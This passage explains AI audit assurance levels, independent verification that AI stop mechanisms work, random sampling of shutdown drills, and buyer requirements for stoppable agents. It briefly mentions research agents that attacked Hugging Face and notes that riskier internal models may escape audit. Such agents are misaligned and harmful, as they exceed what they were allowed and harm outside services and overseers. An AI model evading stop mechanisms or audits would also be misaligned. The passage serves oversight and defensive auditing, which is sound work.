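In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. They want frontier AI in general to meet at least AAL-1, and the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

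AAL-1 provides little assurance that a stop mechanism works, because the auditor accepts most of what the company says. The independent verification that California's experts are considering would need something closer to AAL-2, where auditors gather their own evidence. Even an audit at that level could miss the most dangerous system. An auditor who had tested the stop button on ChatGPT, for example, would have learned nothing about the research agents that attacked Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved product while riskier internal models go unexamined.

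An outside auditor can check a sample of drills instead of repeating them all. Suppose 10% of the drills a company recorded as successes were really failures. An auditor who picked 30 of the recorded successes at random and examined the original evidence for each would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% were wrong, the chance would fall to 26%. The auditor should therefore also run some surprise drills with its own observers, choosing when they happen and which part is broken.

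An online shop can't afford these prices, but it has some influence as a customer. Homeland Security News Wire suggests that buyers, especially in defence, set requirements for stopping the agents they buy. The shop could ask its suppliers for their pass criteria, the number of drills they have run on the current version and every failure they recorded. It could then run a few drills of its own before giving the agent a live payment credential.
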